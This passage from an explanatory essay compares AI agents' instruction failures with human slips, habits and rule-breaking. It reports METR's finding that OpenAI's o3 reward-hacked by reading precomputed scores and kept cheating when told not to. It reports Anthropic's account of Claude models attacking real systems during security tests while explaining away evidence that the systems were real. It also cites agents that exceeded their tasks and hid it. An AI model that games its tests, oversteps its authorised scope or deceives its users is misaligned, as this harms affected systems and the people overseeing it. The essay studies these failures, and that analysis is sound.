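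Such losses can't explain what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw in OpenAI's o3. In one test in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated. When the testers asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 said no ten times out of ten. If o3 already knew this when it made the plan, it lacked intent alignment on that task, because it wasn't trying to do what the user wanted. On a different task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs.

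However, the question came after the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise cheating when asked, but not necessarily that it had recognised it beforehand. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended. Cheating was rare in most of METR's tests. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task.

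### Models that explained the evidence away

A model may also reach a convenient conclusion about its situation that it would reject in another context. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. So far this is a case of false information and an underspecified request, which might have misled a human tester too.

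In July Anthropic had explained the incidents in much this way. It changed its mind after studying how the models dealt with signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 saw many such signs but nearly always explained them away or ignored them, acknowledging them at only about 1 percent of its steps. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so differently during the task.

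Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. At one point in the run, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said they might be real, from about 11 percent to about 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its planned route in every replay only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

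The model's beliefs therefore made some difference, but less than they would for someone who was merely misinformed. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and considers its evidence from the model's internal states weak.

Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to an ordinary misunderstanding. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company because it shared the fictional target's name. In replays, the model was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but in most replays it carried on.

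Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs where Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The misconfiguration therefore can't be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the original incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

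### How people fail to do what they have understood

People often know what to do but don't do it. Sometimes this is a slip, in which someone means to do one thing and does another, like putting the milk in the cupboard. In the 1970s the psychologist James Reason asked 35 people to keep a diary of their slips, and they recorded more than 400 in two weeks. The agent that followed pointers out of a folder of copies and deleted the original files made a similar slip. The parallel is close, and precautions such as backups and a pause before anything irreversible help in both cases.

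Forgetting is a looser parallel, because an agent cannot recall a rule that its harness has cut from its input, whereas a colleague who has forgotten a rule may recall it on seeing the word "contract". Human forgetting is closer to what happens when a rule stays in the agent's input but has less influence on what it does. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder to stay within scope was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

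In 1996 the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described a similar failure in people, which they called goal neglect. Participants read out letters from one side of a screen until a plus or minus sign told them which side to read next. Some ignored the sign, though they could explain afterwards what it meant. This was most common among people with damage to the frontal lobes and people with low scores on a reasoning test. Duncan and colleagues later found that people neglected a rule more when their instructions contained more rules, even ones that didn't apply at the time. Models likewise met each requirement less often when the prompt listed 19 of them. The causes may be quite different, but both people and models can state a rule and still fail to follow it.

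Habit can also interfere with following a clear instruction. In a 1935 experiment, John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green. They took about 74 percent longer than with plain patches of colour, because they read the words automatically.

Models have strong defaults too. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes poker-playing agents that stated a correct rule for when to raise, gave figures that met it, and then played more cautiously. Of the 218 cases in which they misapplied their own rule, 99.5 percent were too cautious, whereas random slips would have gone both ways. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model correctly worked out the best choice in 89 percent of its written reasoning but had trouble acting on it. These defaults resemble human habits only up to a point. Stroop's participants mostly got the colour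 right by slowing down, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 never managed to give a wrong answer on purpose when instructed to.

People also knowingly break rules. A 2010 review of 96 studies found that hospital staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40 percent of the occasions when guidelines required it. The figure was 21 percent before touching a patient and 47 percent afterwards, when their own health was also at stake. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. If an AI agent breaks a manager's rule, that alone doesn't show that a person would have followed it.

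METR provides a rare direct comparison between people and models. People who attempted its tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. But it is some evidence that o3 was more prone to this kind of cheating than people were on the same tests.

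The motives also differ. The people stood to gain money, while o3 received no reward for its score in METR's tests. According to METR, cheating had earned rewards in training, and o3 carried it over to similar tasks. If so, o3's cheating was more like a habit than a teacher's calculated fraud. An employer can discourage fraud by changing what employees stand to gain, but a user can't change the rewards a model received in training.

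Habit is a poor explanation when an agent also hides what it has done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. These 25 are the closest counterparts to a disobedient employee who hides what he did because he knows what his employer wanted. The list can't show how common such cases are, because it includes only bad ones.
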